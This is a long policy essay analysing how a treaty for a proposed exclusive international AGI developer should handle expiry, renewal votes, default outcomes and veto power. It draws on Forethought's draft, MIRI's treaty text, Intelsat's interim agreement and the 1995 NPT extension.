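# Expire by default or continue by default: renewal rules for exclusive technology rights

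## What the renewal clause of an exclusive AGI developer has to settle

An exclusive AGI developer is a proposed international organisation that would have the sole right to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do. States would found it by treaty and ban everyone else on their territory from trying to build AGI. Some advocates want this exclusivity, meaning both the sole right and the ban, to last only for a limited time. A treaty on those terms needs a renewal clause that sets out how the members decide whether the sole right continues and what happens if they make no decision.

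No exclusive AGI developer existed in December 2026. In July of that year, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) described efforts towards any such agreement as still in very early stages. Finke also observed that how these agreements end had received little attention, because the first proposals naturally concentrated on the restrictions themselves. Anyone drafting a renewal clause for such a developer therefore has only proposed designs to work from.

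### The proposals

The idea goes back to October 2023, when Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed making one highly secure facility the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computation, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps used to train a model. Cloud-computing companies would have to refuse larger runs, members would monitor one another, and export controls on chips would hold back countries outside the treaty. Researchers at the facility would start with models no more capable than existing ones and move on only after proving the current ones safe. If they couldn't, they would stop and wait for new evidence. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would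 stay legal everywhere.

Other proposals share the basic design. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews plans published since 2023. Several would regulate AI above one threshold and allow only a central international institution to develop it above a higher one. In Tolga Bilge's proposal, a Joint AI Safety Laboratory would have the sole right to develop AI above 10²³ FLOP. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would set this threshold by a "tolerable" level of risk rather than by a number of FLOP.

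*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a far more concrete design, modelled on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. The draft leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Each country's votes would depend on its investment, and the United States would hold just over half. The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the development. Countries that stayed outside but stopped training frontier models (the most capable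 of their time) would receive a share of the profits and cheap, restricted access to the project's AI. Members would cut the remaining countries out of AI-related trade.

The draft contains two versions of the ban. In the main proposal, members agree to ban all frontier training outside the project. The softer treaty text in the appendix lets members train models above 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approves and inspectors can verify that the models are not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. This is a licensing system run by the project, with a threshold a thousand times MAGIC's. Failing to renew would change less under the appendix version, since it would end a licensing system rather than lift a ban.

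The same treaty text makes the whole arrangement interim. Members are to make "definitive arrangements" within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner, and an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI has arrived. The deadline would be 2035 if AGI came in 2030, and 2045 if it came after 2040. A treaty that entered into force in 2028 could therefore remain interim for seventeen years. A dispute over whether a system counts as AGI would also be a dispute over when the five years began. The draft has no provision for the deadline passing without an agreement.

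In the introduction to *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought presents most of the work as unfinished and as part of a line of research it does not plan to pursue. The draft's author expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and nobody is negotiating over the text. It is useful here because it includes numbers, named members and voting rules, so readers can work out what a given clause would do.

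### Why exclusive, and why only for a time

Advocates of exclusivity argue first that a sole developer would have no rivals to race. According to Finke, several companies want, or claim to want, to slow down and spend more on safety, but each expects its rivals to overtake it if it does. In Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, the main attraction is that researchers could study how to control powerful AI without being locked into a race to build it. Forethought adds that a monopoly would let the developer slow down at the most dangerous point, when AI systems begin to speed up AI research, and sees great value even in pauses of a few months each. A monopoly would also make it easier to stop thieves from copying the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

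These gains depend on everyone else being well behind. If a capable country stays outside, the members are still racing it, and Forethought concedes that a project without China could lead to racing or conflict. Exclusivity also has drawbacks. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that diverse research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central facility, and they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as a possible compromise. Forethought worries mainly about bureaucracy, poor decisions and the concentration of power.

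The concentration of power is also the main reason for a time limit. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that whoever builds AGI first has to choose the written principles that govern its behaviour, and that by default the project's governing board would make the final decision on them. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, the project could gain such an advantage over every state that it became a world government in fact, without anyone having chosen it for that role. How likely this is depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the growth in capabilities is, and Forethought claims only that nobody can rule out the extreme case.

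Another argument for a fixed term is that the founders might otherwise make lasting decisions too early. Designing good institutions for a world with superintelligence is very hard, and Forethought expects people to do it much better after more thought and with help from AI systems. The founders should therefore bind themselves for a fixed number of years and then renegotiate, as the members of Intelsat did. Finke argues more generally that any restriction on AI development forgoes benefits, which is why most proposals for one expect it to end eventually.

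Forethought's argument supports interim *governance*, meaning that the members should reopen the question of who controls the project and how. It does not establish that exclusivity should end. The members could renegotiate every voting rule and keep the monopoly, or they could keep the voting rules and lift the ban on outside development. A renewal clause has to make clear which of these is up for decision. Any clause is limited in the extreme case, because a project with power over every state could disregard an expiry date. The clause therefore matters most in milder scenarios, where the members can still enforce it.

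### What the proposals provide about ending

Hausenloy and colleagues give no duration for MAGIC's monopoly, no procedure for renewing or terminating it, and no voting rules. They explicitly set aside the legal rules needed to enforce the ban. They also write of making the moratorium sustainable in the long term, which suggests that they had no end date in mind.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport for the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a first phase of national measures to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. The second phase adds international institutions, and the third adds scientific work towards AI under human control. The 20 years is how long the first measures should hold, not a legal term that ends with a decision. The executive summary contains no rule for renewing or terminating them and does not describe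 what happens when the period is over.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out full treaty language. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The treaty proposes a halt with no exclusive developer, but its provisions on duration would fit either arrangement. It has unlimited duration. A party may withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula borrowed from arms control. During those 12 months it must give up its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently inoperable, and afterwards it remains exposed to sabotage or military action if it moves towards superintelligence. Review conferences take place every three years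 but cannot end the agreement. Amendments need the consensus of an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, so either country could keep the halt in force against the wishes of every other party.

Finke takes the opposite approach, with an agreement to cap the computation used in training that would end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. Finke argues that fixed terms in general have good precedents in past treaties and that everyone can verify when a date has arrived, but that a date does not depend on whether the danger has passed. Finke also warns that developers who feel sure the agreement will lapse can spend its last years preparing to resume at full speed, and that interested parties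 know exactly when to lobby. Early preparation is a particular problem for a temporary monopoly because it brings back, before the term ends, some of the racing that the monopoly was meant to stop.

Finke considers making the creation of an exclusive developer, a global AI project, a condition for ending a general halt, but notes that the project would still have to decide when to restrict development further and when to lift those restrictions. If the condition required a particular state to take part, that state could prolong the halt by refusing to join.

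### Two defaults

The renewal clause for an exclusive developer can take two basic forms. Under a default-expire rule, exclusivity ends on a set date unless a vote renews it, much as Finke's agreement ends unless somebody acts. Under a default-continue rule, exclusivity continues unless a vote terminates it. Scher and colleagues' agreement also continues by default.

Suppose five countries, with one vote each, run an exclusive developer. A meeting to decide its future is due in December. Three countries want exclusivity to continue and two want it to end.

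| What happens in December | Default-expire rule | Default-continue rule |
|---|---|---|
| The members meet, and a motion needs three votes | The motion to renew passes, 3 to 2. Exclusivity goes on. | The motion to terminate fails, 2 to 3. Exclusivity goes on. |
| The members meet, and a motion needs four votes | The motion to renew fails with three votes. Exclusivity ends. | The motion to terminate fails with two votes. Exclusivity goes on. |
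| The meeting never takes place | Exclusivity ends. | Exclusivity goes on. |

If three of five members support exclusivity and two oppose it, a simple-majority vote renews it under either default. The default matters only if the meeting doesn't take place, whether because of a war, a dispute over the agenda or a host country that refuses visas. Exclusivity then ends under a default-expire rule, even though the majority supports it. If three members opposed exclusivity instead, a cancelled meeting would extend it under a default-continue rule against the majority's wishes. Members can also prevent a vote deliberately. If the treaty requires four members to be present, two opponents can end exclusivity under a default-expire rule by staying away.

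One treaty can contain both kinds of default. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is closely related to MIRI's text and also has unlimited duration. Under it, the head of the proposed agency may immediately tighten or loosen certain limits in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the agency's council approves it. A country that reports a mid-sized training run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days.

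### The choices in order

A drafter first has to define the reversion state, the legal situation that follows if the members make no decision. If the ban on outside development lapses, the drafter also has to settle whether the project continues as one developer among several or closes, and who takes charge of its models if it closes. The immediate effect of a lapse depends on the treaty's compute threshold. MAGIC's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is below the compute used for models that companies had already trained by 2025; Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. A lapse at that threshold would therefore reopen an industry that already had customers and staff.

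The clause must next set the voting threshold and the vote weights. The renewal threshold is the share of votes needed to renew exclusivity under a default-expire rule, and the termination threshold is the share needed to end it under a default-continue rule. As the table shows, raising the threshold from three votes to four makes exclusivity more fragile under default-expire and more durable under default-continue, so a demand for "a high threshold" is ambiguous until the default is fixed. If votes are weighted by investment, one large member may be able to meet the threshold alone or prevent the others from meeting it.

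The treaty also has to state who sets the agenda, meaning who decides which proposals members vote on and when. In Scher and colleagues' agreement, ordinary parties may recommend amendments, but the Executive Council has no duty to adopt them. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft lets any party propose an amendment, but a third of the parties must support considering it. Under a default-continue rule, a member that cannot get a termination motion onto the agenda cannot use its vote to end the exclusive right.

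The clause must then assign the burden of proof, which means deciding which side has to persuade the voters and loses if it fails. Scholefield and colleagues report a disagreement about who bears this burden for individual AI models. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove a model dangerous before they intervene, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence of safety. At a renewal vote, the project might have to show that outside development is still too dangerous, or its critics might have to show that such development is now safe enough. When the evidence is poor, whichever side has the burden may be unable to meet it.

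The drafter still has to protect the renewal clause against amendment. Forethought's treaty text allows amendments by two-thirds of the votes, Scher and colleagues require consensus in the Council, and the book's draft normally requires every party to accept an amendment. If renewal takes four-fifths of the votes and an amendment takes two-thirds, members with at least two-thirds but less than four-fifths can rewrite the renewal clause instead of meeting its threshold.

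## Stating what follows if no decision is taken

A treaty can set a date on which exclusivity "expires" and still leave its members unsure what they may do afterwards. Exclusivity has two parts, the project's right to develop AGI and the ban on everyone else. If the deadline removes the ban, members are free to develop AGI on their own. If it removes only the project's right, frontier development stops for everyone. If a permit system replaces the ban, others may develop AGI under licence. If the deadline removes nothing, the old terms continue until the members replace them. These possible reversion states favour different countries.

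### Four meanings of expiry

Forethought's draft describes the project's assets in enough detail to work through the differences. The project would own its models. If technically feasible, it would encrypt the model weights and split them among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, in data centres with kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could access. Suppose the project's term ends on 31 December and the members have decided nothing.

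If members may then develop AGI freely, the country that can restart fastest gains most. That would probably be the United States. It would host half the computing power and might have most of the researchers, since Forethought's examples of companies the project could hire are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Smaller founders would lose their say over the leading developer. Countries outside the project could train frontier models again without penalty, but they might lose the profits and cheap access they had received for holding back. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired this way in February 2026, with no successor. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group made up largely of developing countries, regretted the expiry in its *Statement by the Republic of Uganda* (2026) and called on the two powers to renew their commitments.

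A general stop would help the countries furthest behind and suit governments that consider AGI too dangerous for anyone to build. It would hurt the project's investors and anyone waiting for the benefits of its next models. A drafter is unlikely to produce this reversion state by accident, because the ban and the inspections have to outlast the arrangement that created them, and they would lapse if the whole treaty ended.

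Under licensing, countries whose companies can meet the conditions gain, and the project's investors lose their monopoly profits. Forethought's treaty text already makes the project the licensing authority and lets it change the compute threshold, so the project would decide whether to admit its own competitors. Falling back to licensing would then change nothing unless the clause named a different authority or set conditions that the project had to apply. Intelsat's members moved towards licensing in 1971, when they allowed separate regional satellite systems after consultation with the organisation.

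Continuing the old terms would benefit the members they favour and hurt those who joined hoping for better terms later. Little would change at first, but the money could run out. Forethought proposes selling shares in stages to pay for successive training runs. If the ban continued and nobody had a duty to pay for the next run, the project would hold a sole right that it could not afford to use, and the result would be close to a general stop.

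The table shows what would probably happen on 1 January to the project's staff, models and chips, and to the inspections that enforce the ban.

| Reversion state | Staff | Models | Chips | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members develop freely | National projects and companies compete to hire them | The project still owns them; if it closes, members may dispute who inherits them | Host countries can try to take over those on their territory | They lose their purpose unless the treaty preserves them separately |
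| Development stops for everyone | Frontier training ends; some staff stay to secure and maintain existing models | They stay in use or go into storage, depending on the treaty | Owners may use them only for permitted work | Inspectors must now watch the project as well |
| Others develop under licence | They can move to licensed developers | The project keeps them and may sell access to rivals | Licence holders can use them for approved runs | Inspectors visit every licensed developer |
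| Old terms continue | They carry on while funding lasts | No change | No change | No change |

### Intelsat's interim agreement, 1964 to 1973

Intelsat's first treaty shows how continuation works. In 1964 the United States wanted a single global satellite system, while European governments wanted the right to set up additional ones. Negotiations faltered on this point, and an interim agreement helped both sides postpone it, according to *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?* (Schwartz, 1986). The agreement took effect on 20 August 1964 (*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, UK Treaty Series, 1966). It appointed the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private American company set up under a 1962 act of Congress, to manage the system. A committee of the investors supervised Comsat.

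Article IX set out the steps towards a permanent agreement. The committee had to recommend "definitive arrangements" within a year of the global system becoming operational, and by 1 January 1969 at the latest. Its report had to reflect all shades of opinion and consider whether to make the interim arrangements permanent. The United States then had to convene a conference within three months of the report. The parties would "seek to ensure" that the new arrangements were established as early as practicable, "with a view to" their entry into force by 1 January 1970. These phrases obliged governments only to try. If they failed, one sentence in Article XV kept the interim agreement in effect until the definitive one entered into force.

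The members missed their target by more than three years. The conference opened in February 1969. Abbott Washburn, who took over the US delegation at the end of that year, recalled in Seavey's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that its first chairman had expected to finish in a single meeting. The talks took 27 months. Japan and Australia put together a package of compromises in 1970, but the delegates needed another year to settle the remaining issues. They concluded the text in May 1971 and opened it for signature on 20 August. It entered into force on 12 February 1973, so the interim terms lasted almost eight and a half years.

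The last part of the delay came from the rule for entry into force, which appears in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). The new agreement would take effect 60 days after two-thirds of the states in the interim agreement had joined it, provided that those states accounted for at least two-thirds of the investment quotas. Washburn counts 79 members at the end of the talks, so two-thirds meant 53 governments. A group of small countries could therefore delay the replacement by being slow to ratify, and the United States could do so alone because Comsat held over half of the quotas.

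The agreement also had to enter into force within 18 months of opening for signature, which meant by 20 February 1973. To allow for the 60 days, the members had to reach both two-thirds marks by 22 December 1972. They did so on 14 December, after five governments, including those of Iran, South Korea and Argentina, had joined in three days. If they had needed nine more days, they would have had to agree on a new way to bring the agreement into force, and Article XV would have kept the 1964 terms in effect in the meantime.

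Every month of delay benefited Comsat and the United States. Washburn described the early organisation as "very much a creature of the United States", and the other members wanted an international staff to take control of it sooner. Comsat remained the manager until the new agreement took effect, and then had a management contract for the agreement's first six years. Delay therefore also postponed the end of that contract, which eventually came in February 1979. The members limited this advantage by requiring a Director General to take charge by the end of 1976, with Comsat working under that person.

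Under Article XV, the United States had no reason to hurry, but that doesn't mean the Americans stalled on purpose. Washburn recalled that Comsat's managers saw change as inevitable, and that the question of regional systems alone took weeks of argument. He had been the US negotiator, though, and was looking back after 14 years, so he was hardly a neutral witness to American motives.

The members had to reopen the question of separate systems after roughly five years, but nothing in the agreement ended the interim arrangements at that point. Schwartz, however, describes the arrangements' effectiveness as "limited to five years", after which that question would be open again. On this reading, the system would have lost its legal basis in August 1969, when it had 68 members and satellites over three oceans, and would have gone without one for three and a half years. The mistake is easy to make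 because the agreement is labelled interim and contains a target date. A drafter can prevent it by using separate provisions for the negotiation deadline and the date on which rights end.

Article XV also continued the rules more reliably than the funding. The 1964 agreement based contributions on an estimated cost of $200 million, and investors did not have to share any cost above that. Any government could leave on three months' notice if it paid what it owed, including its share of future costs under existing contracts. Such an exit did little harm to a satellite network, but in an AGI treaty it would release a member from the ban within three months. The continued rules would then bind only the countries that chose to stay.

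Intelsat's handover in 1973 was gradual. The new agreement ended the old one for every member, including those that had not yet ratified. West Germany and Italy ratified only in the middle of 1973, but both had already begun to apply the new terms provisionally. Ownership of the satellites, which the investors had held jointly, passed to the organisation. The board had a year to begin a study of permanent management and four years to report on it. The members had to choose a structure within five years, and the new management had to be fully in place by the end of the sixth. An AGI project whose exclusivity lapsed would have no such transition period unless its treaty provided one.

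### The missing fallback in Forethought's draft

Forethought's draft keeps Intelsat's promise of definitive arrangements but has no equivalent of Article XV. Suppose the deadline, five years after AGI arrives, passes without agreement. A member that wanted to keep the ban could argue that nothing in the treaty ends it. A member that wanted to build AGI alone could reply that it had accepted the ban only as part of an interim arrangement, and that the interim period was over. Both readings are defensible, and the members might have to choose between them when AGI already exists.

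Physical control could then matter more than the legal argument. Forethought intends the kill switches and split weights to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once AGI exists. But if exclusivity had lawfully ended, an American restart might not breach the treaty, and a founder that used a kill switch to prevent it could itself be in breach. The draft does not settle whether these safeguards outlast the interim period.

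The deadline is also unclear. The draft requires members to have "made" definitive arrangements in time, which could mean that they have agreed on a text, signed it or brought it into force. At Intelsat, almost 21 months passed between the first and the last of these. The draft leaves out the procedure in Article IX, so nobody has to write a report or convene a conference. It also sets no minimum terms for the permanent settlement, whereas Intelsat's members agreed in 1964 that any later arrangement would stay open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments and give every party a chance to influence general policy.

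Copying Article XV would close the main gap with one sentence. It would also turn a temporary monopoly into one that continues by default, perhaps for many years, and the United States would again be well placed to wait. Letting the ban lapse could restart the race between countries that the project was meant to prevent. A drafter who wants neither could write a two-stage fallback, for example: "If definitive arrangements are not in force by the deadline, the present terms continue for twelve months. After that, every developer, including the project, needs a licence from an independent inspectorate for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP." The second stage would work only if the inspectorate already existed and had its own budget.

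### The 1995 extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, also divides its members into a few states that have a dangerous technology and many that give it up. In return, the nuclear-weapon states undertake to pursue disarmament, and the others may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Many governments initially did not want to accept this division permanently. Article X(2) therefore required a conference after 25 years to decide, by a majority of the parties, whether the treaty would "continue in force indefinitely" or be extended for one or more fixed periods. The article did not include termination as an option or specify what would happen if the conference reached no decision.

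Lawyers could read this silence in two ways. Thomas Graham, then general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in the *Virginia Journal of International Law* that the treaty would continue until the parties agreed otherwise. This was his personal view, though it suited a government that wanted the treaty to last. No sentence in the article ends the treaty, which supports his reading. But the article also refers to extending the treaty, which would be unnecessary if it continued anyway.

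In February 1993 a workshop organised by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Harvard University considered what would happen if the conference decided on no extension, or only a short one. Its report warned that some technically advanced states that had given up nuclear weapons might begin to reconsider. This does not directly conflict with Graham, who was writing about what would follow if the conference made no decision at all. Still, two years before the conference had to meet, participants were planning for no extension, an outcome that Article X(2) did not list.

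Nobody ever had to resolve the question. The official record, United Nations (1995), lists three rival proposals submitted by the deadline of 5 May. South Africa had earlier argued for a rolling 25-year extension, an idea first proposed by the arms control lawyer George Bunn. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reports that few other non-aligned states supported it, and that South Africa switched to supporting indefinite extension under pressure from the United States and its allies. Just before the conference, observers counted a bare majority for indefinite extension. That was legally enough, but according to the Acronym Institute, there was a shared understanding from the beginning that it would not be enough politically. The parties sought consensus instead and made the treaty permanent without a vote.

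States without nuclear weapons received three things in exchange. The first was a stronger review process. Under the NTI's *Decisions and Resolution Adopted at the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference*, later review conferences would look ahead as well as back and evaluate whether states had kept their undertakings. The second was a set of principles and objectives for non-proliferation and disarmament, which South Africa had wanted to guide the parties without amending the treaty. The third was a resolution, sponsored by Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, calling for a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East. PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* describes such a zone as one of the non-nuclear states' conditions for the deal.

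The extension was immediately permanent, but the promises made with it depended on what governments did later. At the opening of the 2026 review conference, the Non-Aligned Movement called the review process an essential element of the 1995 package and asked why it had failed to bring about disarmament. It insisted that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. It also demanded implementation of the Middle East resolution, which it described as part of the package that had made the extension possible. In Nosenko's *The Middle East and the NPT* (2026), the former Egyptian foreign minister Nabil Fahmy complained that the resolution's three sponsors had not pursued it seriously in 30 years.

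The 2026 conference then ended without an agreed document, as those of 2015 and 2022 had. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the first draft included the principle that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession, but the final draft left it out. *A Broken Bargain?*, an analysis of the outcome by the British think tank BASIC, argues that governments increasingly treat the treaty's linked obligations as separate, which weakens the exchange on which it rests. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the final impasse largely to a sentence about Iran, which the United States insisted on keeping and Iran refused to accept. The failure is therefore not a clear judgment on the 1995 deal, and the non-nuclear states' complaints are better evidence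 that they feel they received less than they were due.

Permanence kept the treaty in force through all three failures. It has 191 parties, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out after the conference that their legal obligations remain. If the parties had chosen a single 25-year extension in 1995, the treaty would probably have ended in 2020, because Article X(2) provides for only one extension conference. A rolling extension could have required a decision that year, when the pandemic forced the parties to postpone their review conference until 2022. The treaty's survival would then have depended on whether each new period began automatically or needed a vote.

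Countries that give up AGI development could find themselves in a similar position. Besides profits and access, Forethought's project would promise them not to use AI against their sovereignty. If exclusivity became permanent or continued indefinitely, they would have no later renewal vote at which to object that the project had broken these promises. The fallback can protect them by letting exclusivity continue past the deadline only while the project pays what it owes and an outside auditor confirms that it does.

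### Checklist for the fallback sentence

1. Fix the deadline as a date and an hour. If the period starts with the arrival of AGI, name the body that certifies the arrival, and add a latest date in case it never does.
2. Require a successor agreement to be "in force" by the deadline. If it is enough for the members to have signed one, provide for the months or years of ratification.
3. Cover every way of failing to decide, including a meeting that never takes place, too few members present, no proposal on the agenda and a vote that falls short.
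4. Deal separately with the project's right to develop and the ban on everyone else. Do not rely on words such as "interim", "temporary" or "expires" to settle either.
5. If the old terms continue, set a final date and state what happens then. If there is to be no final date, write that openly so that nobody joins under a false impression.
6. Provide a budget for any continuation, and specify who must pay if it lasts longer than planned.
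7. Name the owner of the models after the deadline, the number of founders who must agree to decrypt the weights, and the circumstances in which anyone may still use a kill switch.
8. Give the staff and the contractors a notice period, and state whether host countries may take over the chips on their territory.
9. Keep the inspectors in place, with access and funding that do not depend on the project's survival.
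10. If development continues under licence, name an authority other than the project, and settle what happens to an application that it does not answer.
11. State whether members may withdraw during the continuation, how much notice they must give, and whether the ban still binds them afterwards.
12. List the promises to other countries on which continuation depends, and name who decides whether the project has kept them.

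## Working out who can block a renewal or a termination

How much support exclusivity needs to continue depends on both the default (what happens without a decision) and the voting threshold. The *survival share* is the smallest share of support that keeps exclusivity in place. Drafters can use it to compare clauses that look quite different.

### The survival share

Suppose every member votes, with a share *s* for keeping exclusivity and 1 − *s* for ending it. Under a default-expire rule with renewal threshold *r*, exclusivity survives if *s* is at least *r*. Under a default-continue rule with termination threshold *t*, exclusivity ends if 1 − *s* is at least *t*, so it survives if *s* is greater than 1 − *t*.

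If termination takes two-thirds of the votes, just over one-third can keep exclusivity in place. When all votes are cast, a clause that let just over one-third of the votes renew exclusivity would have the same result. That clause would look strange because it openly lets a minority prolong a monopoly that almost two-thirds of the votes oppose. The two-thirds termination threshold gives the minority the same power but sounds like an ordinary safeguard.

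| Rule | Support that exclusivity needs to survive |
|---|---|
| Renewal by four-fifths | 80% |
| Renewal by two-thirds | 66.7% |
| Renewal by simple majority | Just over 50% |
| Termination by simple majority | 50% |
| Termination by two-thirds | Just over 33.3% |
| Termination by four-fifths | Just over 20% |

A simple majority means more than half, so under that requirement default-expire and default-continue give different results only in an exact tie. Under a two-thirds requirement, the default matters far more. If support for exclusivity is above one-third but below two-thirds, exclusivity ends under default-expire and continues under default-continue.

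### Absent voters and missed meetings

These equivalences hold only if everyone votes. The treaty requires more than half of all the votes that members hold, so staying away has the same effect as voting for the default. Suppose members with 45% of the votes want to keep exclusivity, members with 40% want to end it, and members with 15% stay away. If exclusivity expires by default, a motion to renew gets 45% and fails, so exclusivity lapses. If it continues by default, a motion to terminate gets 40% and fails, so exclusivity survives.

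The two clauses that seemed identical can also give different results when voters are absent. Suppose 30% want to keep exclusivity, 50% want to end it and 20% are absent. A motion to renew fails if it needs just over one-third of all eligible votes, and a motion to terminate fails if it needs two-thirds, so exclusivity ends under the first clause and continues under the second.

A treaty can avoid this by counting only votes cast. In the first example, supporters then have 45 of 85 votes, or 53%, and exclusivity survives under either default. For ordinary decisions, Intelsat's 1964 agreement counted votes cast. Forethought's treaty text requires two-thirds of "vote share" for major decisions and doesn't specify whether that means votes held or votes cast.

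If a treaty counts only the votes cast, it needs a quorum, a minimum attendance that stops a handful of members from deciding for everyone. A quorum can also let large members block a decision. In 1964, Comsat cast the American votes on Intelsat's committee and began with 61% of the total. According to the text in the UK Treaty Series, a meeting needed members whose combined votes exceeded the largest member's by at least 8.5 points, which meant 69.5%. The other members had only 39%, so Comsat could prevent any meeting by staying away. It could not hold one with Britain alone, because Britain's 8.4% was 0.1 points short.

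The permanent agreement, INTELSAT (1971), made boycotts harder. The board could meet if a majority of its governors attended and held two-thirds of the votes. It could also meet if all but three governors attended, however few votes they had, so the largest member could no longer stop a meeting by itself.

Whoever controls the agenda can also bring about the default outcome by leaving the motion off it. The 1971 agreement offered some protection against this by letting one-third of the member states force an extraordinary meeting of Intelsat's assembly, where each state had one vote.

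The UN Security Council adopted a stronger protection in Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and is reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). Once a party to the deal complained of serious violations, the Council had to vote within 30 days on whether to keep its earlier sanctions lifted. If no member proposed the motion within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. A renewal clause could copy this: "The chair shall put a motion to renew to the vote at least 60 days before the deadline, whether or not a member has proposed one." The chair could not then block the vote, although members could still deny the meeting a quorum.

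### Veto players under Forethought's weights

The political scientist George Tsebelis calls an actor a *veto player* if the status quo cannot change without that actor's agreement. In a renewal clause, "status quo" could mislead, because exclusivity is the existing arrangement but ends under a default-expire rule if the members agree on nothing. The reversion state is therefore the better baseline. A veto player is then a member, or a group voting together, whose consent the others need to avoid or change the reversion state. By withholding consent, a veto player can end exclusivity under default-expire or preserve it under default-continue.

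Forethought assigns 52% of the project's equity to the United States and 15% to the other eight founders together. It reserves 10% for countries in good standing, mainly those that don't train frontier models without permission. The remaining 23% is for sale to companies, individuals and other countries. Votes are proportional to equity. Suppose for now that countries buy all the shares on sale, all the equity carries votes and everyone votes.

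| Rule | Can the United States end exclusivity alone? | Can it preserve exclusivity alone? | What can the others do without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal by two-thirds | Yes | No | End exclusivity, if more than a third of all votes oppose renewal |
| Termination by two-thirds | No | Yes | Preserve exclusivity, if more than a third of all votes oppose termination |
| Simple majority, either default | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

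Under both two-thirds rules, the voters other than the United States have only 48% between them, well short of the threshold. The United States can therefore force expiry under default-expire and continuation under default-continue. Its power to force expiry is especially awkward if the ban on outside development lapses with exclusivity, because the United States is also the country best placed to restart development alone.

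The other members can block a two-thirds motion only if they together hold more than a third of the votes. The eight smaller founders and the buyers of the 23% can do this, with a combined 38%. The countries in good standing can't block a motion with either group alone, since they would have 25% with the founders and 33% with the buyers, a third of a percentage point short.

For the same reason, the nine founders can only just pass a two-thirds motion when everyone else opposes it. Together they have 67%, so losing any founder with more than a third of a percentage point would defeat the motion. The smaller founders average 1.9% each.

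All this assumes that renewal takes a two-thirds vote. Forethought's treaty text requires two-thirds for a list of major decisions, including the choice of contractor, the release of model weights and amendments to the treaty. Every other decision takes a simple majority, and renewing or terminating exclusivity is not on the list. If members added a renewal vote but left it off the list, the United States could decide the result by itself. If they could extend exclusivity only by amending the treaty, they would need two-thirds.

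Enforcement is on the list, so the project would need two-thirds of the votes to act against a country that broke the ban. The United States could block such action even if it had broken the ban itself. It could therefore make exclusivity ineffective without any vote on renewal, while exclusivity formally stayed in force.

Forethought's main proposal, unlike its treaty text, also requires two-thirds of the founders, or six out of nine, to agree to major decisions. The United States would keep its veto but would need at least five other founders to pass a motion, and any four founders would gain a veto. Four average smaller founders hold 7.5% of the equity, but they could end the monopoly under a default-expire rule, or prolong it under a default-continue rule, against the wishes of all the other members.

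### Shares that carry no vote

Companies and individuals can buy shares in Forethought's project, but only countries can vote. If companies buy the whole 23% and only voting equity counts, the total falls from 100% to 77%. The United States' 52% is then 67.5% of the total, enough to meet a two-thirds threshold alone.

This might happen even if companies bought no shares. Forethought would sell the 23% in stages, and unsold shares presumably carry no votes. The United States could therefore start with 67.5% of the votes and keep that share until other countries bought in. Voting weights could be very different at an early renewal vote than at a later one.

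It is also unclear whether the reserved 10% carries votes. Forethought gives this equity to countries and says countries have voting rights. But seats on its governing board go only to countries with more than 1% of the investment, and countries in good standing receive their reserved shares without investing. The following table shows how much the answer matters.

| Which equity carries votes | United States | Eight other founders | Countries in good standing | Countries that bought shares |
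|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 23.0% |
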